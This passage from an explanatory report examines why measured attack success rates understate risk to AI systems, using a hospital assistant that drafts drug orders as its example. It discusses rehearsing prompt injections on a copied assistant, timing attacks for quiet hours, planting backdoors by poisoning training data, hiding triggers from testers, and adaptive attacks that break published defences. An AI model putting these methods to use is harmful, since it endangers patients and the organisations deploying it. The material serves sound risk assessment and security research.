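An attacker may not need to make all these attempts against the real target. Someone who wants to attack the hospital could open an account with the company that supplies the language model, build an imitation of the assistant, test letters on it and send the hospital only those that work.

The two-group numbers show what this gains, if they now describe letters instead of hospitals. A fifth of the attacker's letters work 46 percent of the time against the hospital's assistant, and the rest work 1 percent of the time. An attacker who sends a new, untested letter each time has a 10 percent chance with each. Another attacker tests letters on an exact copy and keeps the first that succeeds. The better letters produce 92 percent of all successes, so that letter is very likely one of them, and its chance of working at the hospital is 42 percent. In general:

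chance after one successful rehearsal = average p + (variance of p ÷ average p)

The variance that lowers the curve for repeated attempts also makes a rehearsed attempt more likely to succeed. If every letter had the same 10 percent chance of working, rehearsal would not help. If one letter in ten always worked and the others never did, rehearsal would raise the attacker's chance to 100 percent. Testers who tried each letter once would report an ASR of about 10 percent in both cases. When an attacker can rehearse, the relevant figure is the success rate of the best attack they can find, which an average over a test set does not show.

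An attacker's copy of the hospital's system is imperfect, because the attacker may not know the hospital's instructions to the model, its filters or the format of its records. But attacks often carry over from one system to another. In the public competition, attacks that worked against Opus 4.5 often worked against other companies' models too, and CAISI's testers wrote attacks for one simulated workplace that also worked in others. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newest ones.

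An attacker that trains more can succeed far more often. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 coding scenarios. According to Anthropic, 90.93 percent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 with probes had the lowest attempt-level rate of any model with safeguards, 12.80 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A report that gave only the attempt-level rate would place Fable 5.1 with probes below the 15 percent limit.

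Anthropic regards this as a useful stress test rather than a model of expected attacks. The attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and then gets 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. These are sound reasons to expect a lower rate in practice, but they are weaker for a product that hundreds of hospitals buy, because an employee at any of them could practise on a real copy.

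### Limiting the attempts

Many settings do limit the number of attempts. A system can lock a user out after repeated failures, as a fingerprint reader does, and some opportunities arise only once. Solving the formula for the number of attempts shows that, to keep the chance of any success below 15 percent, a designer can allow at most one attempt at an ASR of 10 percent, three at 5 percent or 16 at 1 percent. At an ASR of 15 percent, a single attempt already reaches that limit.

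Detection works like a cap whose length is uncertain. Suppose that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

With an ASR of 10 percent, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 53 percent if the hospital notices one failure in ten, 18 percent if it notices half and 11 percent if it notices nine in ten. Good detection can therefore keep the risk from unlimited attempts close to the risk from a single attempt. But the hospital has to notice attempts that did no harm. If the assistant ignores a hidden instruction and summarises the rest of the letter, the hospital may never learn that it was attacked. Probes that flag such text can help if somebody acts on the flags.

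Both measures also require the defender to recognise a returning attacker. A hospital can block a sender's address, but the next letter may come from a new one. A limit at each hospital also doesn't protect hospitals as a group. If an attacker sends one letter to each of 1,000 hospitals and 10 percent of the letters work, about 100 assistants will draft a wrong order. An altered road sign raises the same problem because thousands of cars may pass it, even if each passes only once.

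The effort and expense of each attempt can matter as much as the number allowed. CAISI limits its warning about repetition to attackers who can try again without significant expense. If targets are equally difficult, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, which is ten at an ASR of 10 percent and a hundred at 1 percent. When each attempt costs a cent, lowering the ASR from 10 to 1 percent raises the average cost of a success from ten cents to a dollar, which is too little to deter anyone. But an attacker who has to tamper with a hospital device in person would need a hundred break-ins on average instead of ten, and few attackers would get that far.

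Rehearsing on a copy undermines these protections because the hospital cannot see the failures or count them towards its cap. In the example, three attempts with untested letters give the attacker a 27 percent chance of success, but using a letter that has already worked once on an exact copy raises this to 78 percent. The attacker can also save all three attempts for a night when few staff are on duty to catch a wrong dose.

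## Why does it matter that an attacker chooses when the failure happens?

Waiting for a quiet night is one case of a broader advantage. Engineers usually treat a fault as less dangerous if the conditions that set it off are rare. An attacker who can create those conditions does not have to wait for them, and their rarity then protects nobody. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A fault that appears only under rare conditions causes few accidents, so an engineer can discount its risk in proportion to their rarity.
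2. An attacker who knows the conditions can create them deliberately.
3. The attacker can also wait for the moment when a failure would do most harm, and can strike many copies of the same model together.
4. The engineer therefore cannot apply the discount to failures that somebody causes on purpose.

An attacker can choose when to exploit an accidental weakness as well as a backdoor, but first has to discover what sets the weakness off. Whoever plants a backdoor knows its trigger from the start.

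### A failure once in a thousand years

Suppose a bedside device sets the rate of a patient's drip from sensor readings. It takes a reading about every three seconds, or 10 million a year. One pattern, the trigger, occurs naturally once in a billion readings, and the device delivers a wrong dose in 10 percent of those cases.

failures by chance = inputs × share of inputs with the trigger × chance of a fault after the trigger

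failures by attack = number of times someone presents the trigger × chance of a fault after the trigger

| | By chance | If someone presents the trigger 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers a year | 0.01 | 100 |
| Failures a year, if a fault follows 10% of triggers | 0.001 | 10 |
| Failures a year, if a fault follows 1% of triggers | 0.0001 | 1 |

The device fails by chance once in a thousand years, and a manufacturer might reasonably leave such a fault alone. Under attack, it fails ten times a year. The ratio between these two rates comes entirely from the number of triggers, so lowering the success rate doesn't change it. If the manufacturer cuts the success rate from 10 to 1 percent, the device under attack still fails a thousand times as often as the original did by chance. Presenting the trigger once carries as much risk as a century of ordinary use. The manufacturer's original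 estimate is valid only if attackers present the trigger to a given device less than about once a century.

An attacker who chooses when the failure happens widens the gap between the harm from attacks and the harm from random failures. Suppose a wrong dose does serious harm only when no nurse will check on the patient for a while, which is true 1 percent of the time. Random failures would then cause serious harm once in 100,000 years, but an attacker who watches the ward can make nearly every failure harmful.

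The number of copies also matters. A thousand such devices suffer about one chance failure a year between them, and two failures within the same hour about once in 9,000 years. An attacker who presents the trigger to all of them at once causes about 100 simultaneous failures. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on several kinds of backdoor, including one that responds to context such as a date. Every copy would meet a date trigger on the same day, so the attacker may not have to reach each device. A 10 percent rate per input would then offer little protection, because each device takes 20 readings a minute and each reading is another chance to fail.

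For a backdoor, the chance figure in the table is low by design, because whoever plants one picks a rare trigger.

### Choosing the moment on the road

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the timing of an attack can matter in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The researchers simulated attacks on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many cars. They first released the work in 2023, and the version of OpenPilot they tested is now several years old.

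The attack slightly altered the camera images so that the software overestimated the distance to the car ahead and sped up when it should have slowed down. In each run, the simulated car approached a slower one at 60 mph. The researchers compared several strategies, running each 1,000 times with all other safety features switched off.

| Changes to the image | Moment | Runs that ended in a collision |
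|---|---|---|
| Optimised by the team's method | Random | 3.5% |
| Optimised by the team's method | Chosen | 100% |
| Optimised by an existing general method | Chosen | 53.4% |
| Random | Chosen | 0.7% |

The attacker chose moments when the car was already close behind a slower one, which happens constantly in traffic. A tester who launched the optimised attack at random times would have reported an attack success rate of 3.5 percent, well below the 15 percent limit, even though the same attack caused a collision every time it was launched at a chosen moment.

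Some of that difference may come from duration, because the random strategy also varied the length of each attack from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Timing also achieved little without optimised changes to the image, since the rate for random changes was only 0.7 percent. The 3.5 percent figure is not an estimate of how often such accidents happen naturally, because optimised changes do not arise by chance.

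Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver, who reacted after 2.5 seconds, and with automatic checks on the car's commands. The optimised attack at chosen moments still caused a collision in 82.6 percent of runs when automatic emergency braking was off or relied on the same altered images. When the emergency brakes had a separate camera, the rate fell to 48.7 percent, and the brakes came on in every run but often too late. The weaker attacks caused no collisions once the driver and checks were in place. A simulated driver sensitive enough to notice very slight changes in the image also defeated the strongest attack.

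The team also drove a real car running OpenPilot towards a plastic-pipe mock-up of another car. Under attack, the car hit the mock-up about two seconds or less after the warning, even though its emergency braking had engaged. The evidence covers one product and one trial set-up, and the researchers acknowledge that their driver model is simple and that other cars may have further checks.

The result fits a point about terrorism that Brown and Cox made more than a decade earlier in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* close to 1, waits longer and succeeds more often than an impatient attacker against the same target, so no single success rate from a test applies to both.

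### Backdoors that seldom activate

A low success rate can help the attacker, because it makes a backdoor harder to find. A backdoor that activates in response to only one trigger in ten may look like a failed attack.

A backdoor that activates only 10 percent of the time is harder to detect, partly because a tester who tries the right trigger once has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual. She would need 29 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, compared with one if the backdoor always activated. Because she doesn't know which trigger is right, she must also try each wrong one 29 times.

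Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried this kind of search on language models they had backdoored themselves. One of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They attached 12,000 random words and word fragments, along with a list of likely triggers, to such requests and ranked them by how often the model complied. At 29 tries each, the random strings alone would take 348,000 tests. The planted trigger had a high success rate in most models, but in one it ranked in the middle because many unrelated strings worked better. The most successful of their other methods identified the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, and two never did. The backdoors were simple, and the researchers knew what behaviour to look for. They could easily tell that something was odd about the models, though, which may be enough for a hospital that can choose a different supplier.

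Wen and colleagues give a mathematical account of the same difficulty. Many services speed up a large language model by having a small one draft the next few words, which the large one accepts or rejects. If a trigger makes the large model depart from its usual behaviour, it rejects more of the drafts, and an operator can watch for the change. For a small model without the backdoor, they prove that

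drop in acceptance rate ≥ ASR × change in output − 2 × normal disagreement

The change in output is how far the large model's responses shift when the backdoor works, on a scale from 0 to 1. The normal disagreement is how much the two models differ on ordinary inputs, on the same scale. With invented values of 0.9 for the change and 0.1 for the disagreement, a backdoor that always works lowers the acceptance rate by at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For one that works 10 percent of the time, the formula gives 0.09 − 0.2, which is negative, so it does not guarantee any drop. With these values, the formula guarantees a drop only when the ASR is above about 22 percent.

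A weak backdoor can still be detected, even without a guarantee. The formula concerns the average over all inputs with the trigger, but when a weak backdoor does activate, that one response may differ from normal as much as a strong backdoor's would. A monitor that scores each response separately could still catch it, so weakness mainly helps a backdoor get through testing before launch. Wen and colleagues think the trade-off favours the defender, because an attacker can hide only by giving up effectiveness. That is persuasive for an attacker who wants reliable control of a chatbot, but less so for one who needs only a single wrong dose and can therefore give up much of the backdoor's effectiveness.

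### Planting and presenting a trigger

All this assumes that someone has already planted a backdoor. The evidence is mixed on how hard that is.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a language model may take far less material than researchers had assumed. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, from 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 13 billion. For the largest models, which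 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to hide them. Developers collect much of this text from the public web, so an attacker can plant documents without breaking into any system. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

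Another result in the same study is more reassuring. The team planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then kept training the model on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from near 100 percent, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in. The team did not test whether a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, or demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than altering a dose for a particular kind of patient, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour would require more poisoned documents.

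If clean training reduces a backdoor's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 10, the backdoor becomes less useful to an attacker but may also become harder for testers to find. The study did not examine this, so it is an inference from the detection results.

After planting the backdoor, the attacker still has to get the trigger to the device, which can be harder. If a drip controller takes readings only from a sensor on the patient's arm, the attacker must get to the bedside or into the hospital's network. In the cruise-control study, the attacker needed to change the camera's images while the car was moving, and Zhou and colleagues describe three routes. The choice of route determines whether the attacker can strike many copies of the system at once. Malicious software, perhaps delivered in a corrupted update, could affect a whole fleet, while a wireless connection or a picture displayed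 on the car in front would affect one vehicle.

An attacker can't always create the triggering conditions at will on a well-isolated device. The manufacturer may then be justified in using a somewhat lower risk estimate, but it has to base the reduction on how hard the device is to reach, not on the trigger's once-in-a-billion frequency.

### Simpler weapons and known triggers

Someone who has reached the bedside could also tamper with the drip directly, and an attacker with an easier way to do the same harm has no reason to exploit a rare software fault. This is often reassuring, but less so when the easier way is also easier to stop. Zhou and colleagues tried an attack that bypassed the camera and sent the car false acceleration commands at the same chosen moments. With emergency braking on, it caused a collision in 20.3 percent of runs, compared with 82.6 percent for the altered images,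 because the braking system still had correct information about the road. Fooling a system with altered inputs can also leave less evidence of a crime than cutting a tube.

A manufacturer that discovers a trigger can block it. If the bedside device never needs to act on that pattern of readings, the same update can make every copy ignore it, because the copies are uniform. But the manufacturer can only block triggers it knows about, and Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that finding them is difficult even under favourable conditions. Some triggers are also an unavoidable part of normal operation, such as a car being close behind a slower one. As a partial remedy for language models, Wen and colleagues propose keeping the model in service and diverting only suspicious inputs to a safer fallback. That works where a fallback exists and can respond in time.

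The remaining objection is that very few people may want to sabotage a drip, and fear of prison may deter some of those who do. If attacks on a device happened less than once a century, the manufacturer's original discount would still be justified. But someone would have to show that attacks are that rare, and risk analysts disagree about whether anyone can.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

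The disagreement comes from research on terrorism, where a common formula is:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This closely resembles the earlier formula for expected harm, with threat, the probability of an attack, replacing the number of attempts. An ASR is an estimate of vulnerability. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, most of the literature treats risk as a function of these three quantities.

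Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three numbers are subjective and that the formula ignores correlations between them. To illustrate the second problem, suppose that during the 25 percent of hours when the hospital has the fewest staff, 34 percent of attacks on its assistant lead to a wrong dose, and half of those doses are fatal. At other times, 2 percent of attacks lead to a wrong dose, and one in 20 of those doses is fatal.

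| Method of calculation | Chance that an attack kills a patient |
|---|---|
| Average vulnerability (10%) × average consequence (16.25%) | 1.6% |
| Attack at a random time | 4.3% |
| Attack in the quiet hours | 17% |

The average ASR of 10 percent is accurate here, but multiplying it by the average harm underestimates the risk even for random attacks, because attacks succeed most often in the hours when they do the most harm. If the attacker chooses the time, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

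Brown and Cox added that the threat depends on the defence. Suppose a defender publishes a ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads it avoids the top two because the defender has prepared for them, dismisses the bottom two as unlikely to work, and picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Earthquakes and worn bearings do not respond to forecasts in this way.

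Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker can still learn things the defender does not know. In another example, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B 60 percent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both to 200,000. Defending against B seems the obvious choice, since B is more attractive to the attacker. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, as someone might by rehearsing on a copy of the hospital's assistant. There is a 60 percent chance that B would work, and if it would not, the attacker tries A.

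expected lives saved by defending against B = 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

expected lives saved by defending against both = 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

So the better decision depends on what the attacker can find out, which the original probabilities don't reflect. The same research raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60 to 72 percent.

Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invented these figures to show how:

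| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with B as with A, and A has the higher total only because skilled attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defence against A. If that pushed attackers towards B, the share that succeed would roughly double. A pooled ASR from a public competition could mislead in the same way if the best participants concentrate on certain targets.

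Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article Brown and Cox were answering, defended the conventional method. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that attacks do not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or equipment failures in that respect. They offered expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems.

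Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot use knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both replies are correct, but they prove less than Brown and Cox want. A counterexample shows that the formula can fail, but not how often. Ezell's position is strongest where analysts have good information about a small set of likely attackers. A hospital buying a new AI device has almost no such information, so any figure it enters for threat will be close to a guess.

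### Assuming that the attack occurs

One way to avoid guessing the probability of an attack is to set it to 1. The manufacturer of the bedside device would then assume that someone presents the trigger at the worst moment and ask whether a 10 percent chance of serious harm is tolerable. Brown and Cox describe a similar practice in the US military, which examines how infrastructure would cope with the worst attacks an adversary is capable of. They also recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across all plausible attack probabilities. In their two-plan example, defending against both plans leaves an expected loss of at most 120,000 lives, compared with 300,000 if the defender protects only against B and the attacker picks A. Cox favours models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one.

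If a buyer assumes an attack will happen and imagines a capable enough enemy, almost any device looks unacceptable. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that US officials neglect probability in this way by focusing on worst cases and exaggerating what terrorists can do. It estimates that the extra spending after the attacks of September 2001 would have paid for itself only if it had stopped 1,667 otherwise successful attacks of an assumed size every year, or more than four a day.

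A compromise based on that calculation is to work out how many attacks would justify a precaution, then let the reader judge whether that many are plausible. Suppose an extra check on the hospital's assistant costs $50,000 a year and would stop every attack, and the hospital values the harm from an average wrong dose at $5 million. At a success rate of 10 percent, each attack costs $500,000 on average, so the check pays for itself if it stops one attack every ten years. The medical director can probably judge whether that rate is plausible, even if she could never estimate the actual rate. If the attacker waits for the hours in which 34 percent of attacks work, the check needs to stop only one attack every 34 years.

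## How far can a measured low rate be trusted?

The hospital's break-even calculation assumes that the 10 percent success rate is correct. The extra check would pay for itself by stopping one attack every 80 years if the true rate were 80 percent, but it would have to stop one every year if the rate were 1 percent. Tests of AI systems can be wrong by that much, and the largest recorded errors made systems look safer than they were.

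### Tests that make a system look too safe

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on a Claude model released in October 2024. The agent worked in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11 percent of the time, which is below the 15 percent limit, and the model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's staff and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81 percent of the time.

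The agent was the same in both measurements, so the whole difference came from the attacks. Because anyone can adjust an attack until it works on one particular task, the testers developed their attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured the 81 percent success rate on others they had held back.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used attacks adapted to each defence, such as an automated search that keeps revising the attacks that come closest to working. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

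Two of the defences rely on wording, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside document. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but the automated search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence that SecPO's developers later improved on, went from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks still failed 71 percent of the time.

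Part of the increase arises because a search tries many versions of an attack on each case, so its result is closer to a scenario-level rate than to the rate for a single attempt. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing it would take to break. A hospital might reasonably care about that amount, but Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence strong if a day on a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it.

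Even their automated search missed attacks that people found. The team ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every scenario. SecPO's 8.8 percent came from an automated attacker, so it might also rise if skilled people attempted the attacks.

A test can miss a backdoor for a similar reason. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Researchers usually give the trigger the same strength in training and testing. In practice, compression or poor light can make it fainter, so the team tested each backdoor over a range of strengths and recorded its lowest success rate. For the best backdoor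 trained at a single strength, that rate was 10.61 percent. Mixing two strengths in training raised it to 92.77 percent. A tester who tried only backdoors trained at a single strength would have concluded that a faint trigger was nearly harmless.

The 10.61 percent also needs to be compared with the score when no backdoor works. In another of the team's experiments, on handwritten digits, models without a working backdoor still scored 9.8 percent. The likely reason is that about one image in ten already belongs to the category the attacker wants, so the classifier's correct answer counts as a successful attack. CIFAR-10 also has ten categories, which suggests that an attack scoring 10.61 percent had almost no effect. The hospital should likewise measure how often its assistant drafts a wrong dose when a letter contains no hidden instruction, and compare that rate with the 10 percent.

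### Tests that make a system look too dangerous

Testers often know more than a real attacker would, so Anthropic describes its specially trained attacker as a stress test, and Dziemian and colleagues call the public competition's rates an upper bound for a single exchange. They also advise against treating their rates as measures of a model's security in actual use, because participants spread their effort unevenly across models and methods.

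The competition also ran most models with reasoning switched off, to make the comparison fair to models that have none. When the organisers later reran successful attacks against one model in both modes, 35 percent worked without reasoning and 30 percent with it. A customer who leaves reasoning on may therefore face a somewhat lower attack success rate than the published one, although this comparison covers only one model.

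There is little evidence on how much it helps a defender when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The best evidence comes from one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. This defence runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their search succeeded 95 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know about it.

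In another respect, the competition's rates were probably too low, because they average over everyone who took part, including beginners and people trying out half-formed ideas. Dziemian and colleagues report that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They also identified five families of attacks that worked on several models with small changes, and four of these families each came from a single person.

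The organisers then selected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models. The success rate rose from 0.5 to 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5 to 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These increases are somewhat inflated, because the attacks used on each model included some that had already beaten it. Still, the competition's rate is an upper bound only for attackers with less information than the participants had, and attackers more skilled than the average participant could exceed it.

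### Judges, test cases and averages

A test can use suitable attackers and still count their successes wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an imperfect judge:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failed attacks it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the hospital's judge reports a success rate of 10 percent. If it catches 90 percent of real successes and counts 5 percent of failed attacks as successes, the true rate is 5.9 percent. If it catches only 60 percent of real successes and never counts a failed attack as a success, the true rate is 16.7 percent, which is over the 15 percent limit. When the true rate is low, miscounted failures matter most because nearly all attacks fail. With a true rate of 1 percent, a judge with the first set of error rates would report about 5.9 percent.

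Correcting for these errors requires knowing how often the judge makes them, and that changes from test to test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that perform well on ordinary material can lose accuracy on responses to attacks, by an amount that depends on the combination of attack and model. It also found no consistent connection between individual judges' scores and human assessments. Chouldechova and colleagues mention two judges that often mistook an older Claude model's safe way of responding for harm, and a judge that counted responses without words as successful attacks. An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge instead of the model, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

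Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier when the harm is a specific action. A program can compare the dose in a draft order with the correct one, and 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios included a check of this kind. In most of these, a language model also scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10, and the attack had to score above 7 on every criterion to count as a success. The measured rates depend on that threshold, which the organisers took from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data.

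Badly chosen test cases can distort the measured success rate before a judge scores any responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, many of which models answered without any attack. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to represent political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibits, but only one clearly violated the policy, while two clearly did not and seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests mainly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

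The average attack success rate over a test set can also fall while the danger grows. Suppose 80 of the hospital's 100 documents try to cause a minor dosing error and 20 try to cause a fatal one. Before an update, eight of the minor attacks and two of the fatal ones succeed. After the update, none of the minor attacks succeed, but six of the fatal ones do. The success rate has fallen from 10 to 6 percent, while the number of fatal orders has tripled. For this reason, CAISI recommends reporting the rate for each malicious task separately. In its test, getting the agent to run a malicious program was one of the easier attacks and one of the most harmful.

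Unequal numbers of attempts can also make a comparison misleading, as in the earlier case of 392 responses against one. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a study of 17 jailbreaking methods, in which each method had about 50 attempts per request but unmodified requests had only one. Against a Llama 2 model from Meta, the best method had a success rate of 88 percent, compared with 31 percent for unmodified requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more varied, 83 percent succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83 and 88 percent are not exactly comparable, but repetition may explain most of the method's apparent advantage.

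### What a clean test can prove

Even a test without any of these errors leaves uncertainty from chance. By the formula for repeated attempts, *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

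The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent tests, all clean | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is therefore compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3 percent in scenarios of that kind. A buyer who needs a rate below 1 in 10,000 would have to see about 30,000 tests with no successful attack, and a single successful attack would mean running more tests.

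The true rate may well be far below the 2.3 percent bound, but 129 tests are too few to show it. The same reasoning applies when some attacks succeed. The hospital's 10 successes in 100 attempts give an upper bound of about 16 percent, so the medical director cannot be confident that the rate is below 15 percent, even if the test was otherwise perfect. If she had seen 100 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the bound would be just under 12 percent.

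The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Assistant A from the first example failed only against a forged letter from the pharmacy. If the testers had not thought of that letter and had run the other nine scenarios 100 times each, they would have seen 900 clean attempts, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 0.33 percent. But the repeats would mostly have confirmed what the first few attempts in each scenario had shown. The test would have covered only nine of the kinds of attack the assistant might face, and nine clean scenarios only rule out a vulnerable share above 28 percent. The actual share is 10 percent, because a forged pharmacy letter succeeds every time.

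Most real tests fall between these extremes, because repeated attempts in a scenario are neither identical nor unrelated. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of tests:

effective number = total attempts ÷ (1 + (attempts per scenario − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between attempts in the same scenario runs from 0, when their results are unrelated, to 1, when their results are always the same. If a tester runs 129 scenarios 10 times each without a success, the 1,290 attempts count as 1,290 independent tests at a correlation of 0, about 235 at 0.5 and 129 at 1. The upper bounds on the attack success rate are then roughly 0.2, 1.3 and 2.3 percent. The tester can't estimate the correlation when every attempt fails, so a cautious reader would treat the result as 129 tests.

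The competition's published margins of error have the same weakness. For agents that use tools such as email, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow requires roughly 90,000 independent attempts. The actual attempts came from at most 464 people working on 18 scenarios, and many were small variations on an earlier one. The interval describes how precisely the organisers measured the rate in this competition, and a new set of scenarios could easily produce a rate outside it.

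### The limits of reliability testing

Software engineers met these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would need to run to confirm one of the strictest requirements for such software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

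The difficulty of testing depends on how often the system acts. Butler and Finelli considered flight controls that process ten or more inputs a second. They calculate that a system with the same requirement but only one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. The hospital's assistant is closer to this easier case because it reads a limited number of letters, and a computer can feed it 30,000 test letters fairly quickly. Someone still has to establish the correct order for each letter, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the test.

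Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether finding and fixing faults is a faster route. They analysed the testing of a command and control system whose developers made repairs after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and are fixed first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

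A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Evidence from before the repair then counts only if there is good reason to think that nothing else changed. This is hard to show for a language model, because further training can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault. The hospital could not assume that 30,000 clean tests of one version also applied to the supplier's next version.

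Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate extremely high reliability in systems that depend on complex software, even when engineers combined several kinds of evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard for safety functions that defines the SILs highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding level, but elsewhere states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

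These calculations also require the test inputs to resemble those the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this requirement is usually impossible to meet for images. A camera could record at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, and nobody can list them and draw a random sample. Developers instead fill each category with pictures that are easy to find. When researchers built new test sets using the same procedures as two well-known ones, classifiers did much worse on the new sets.

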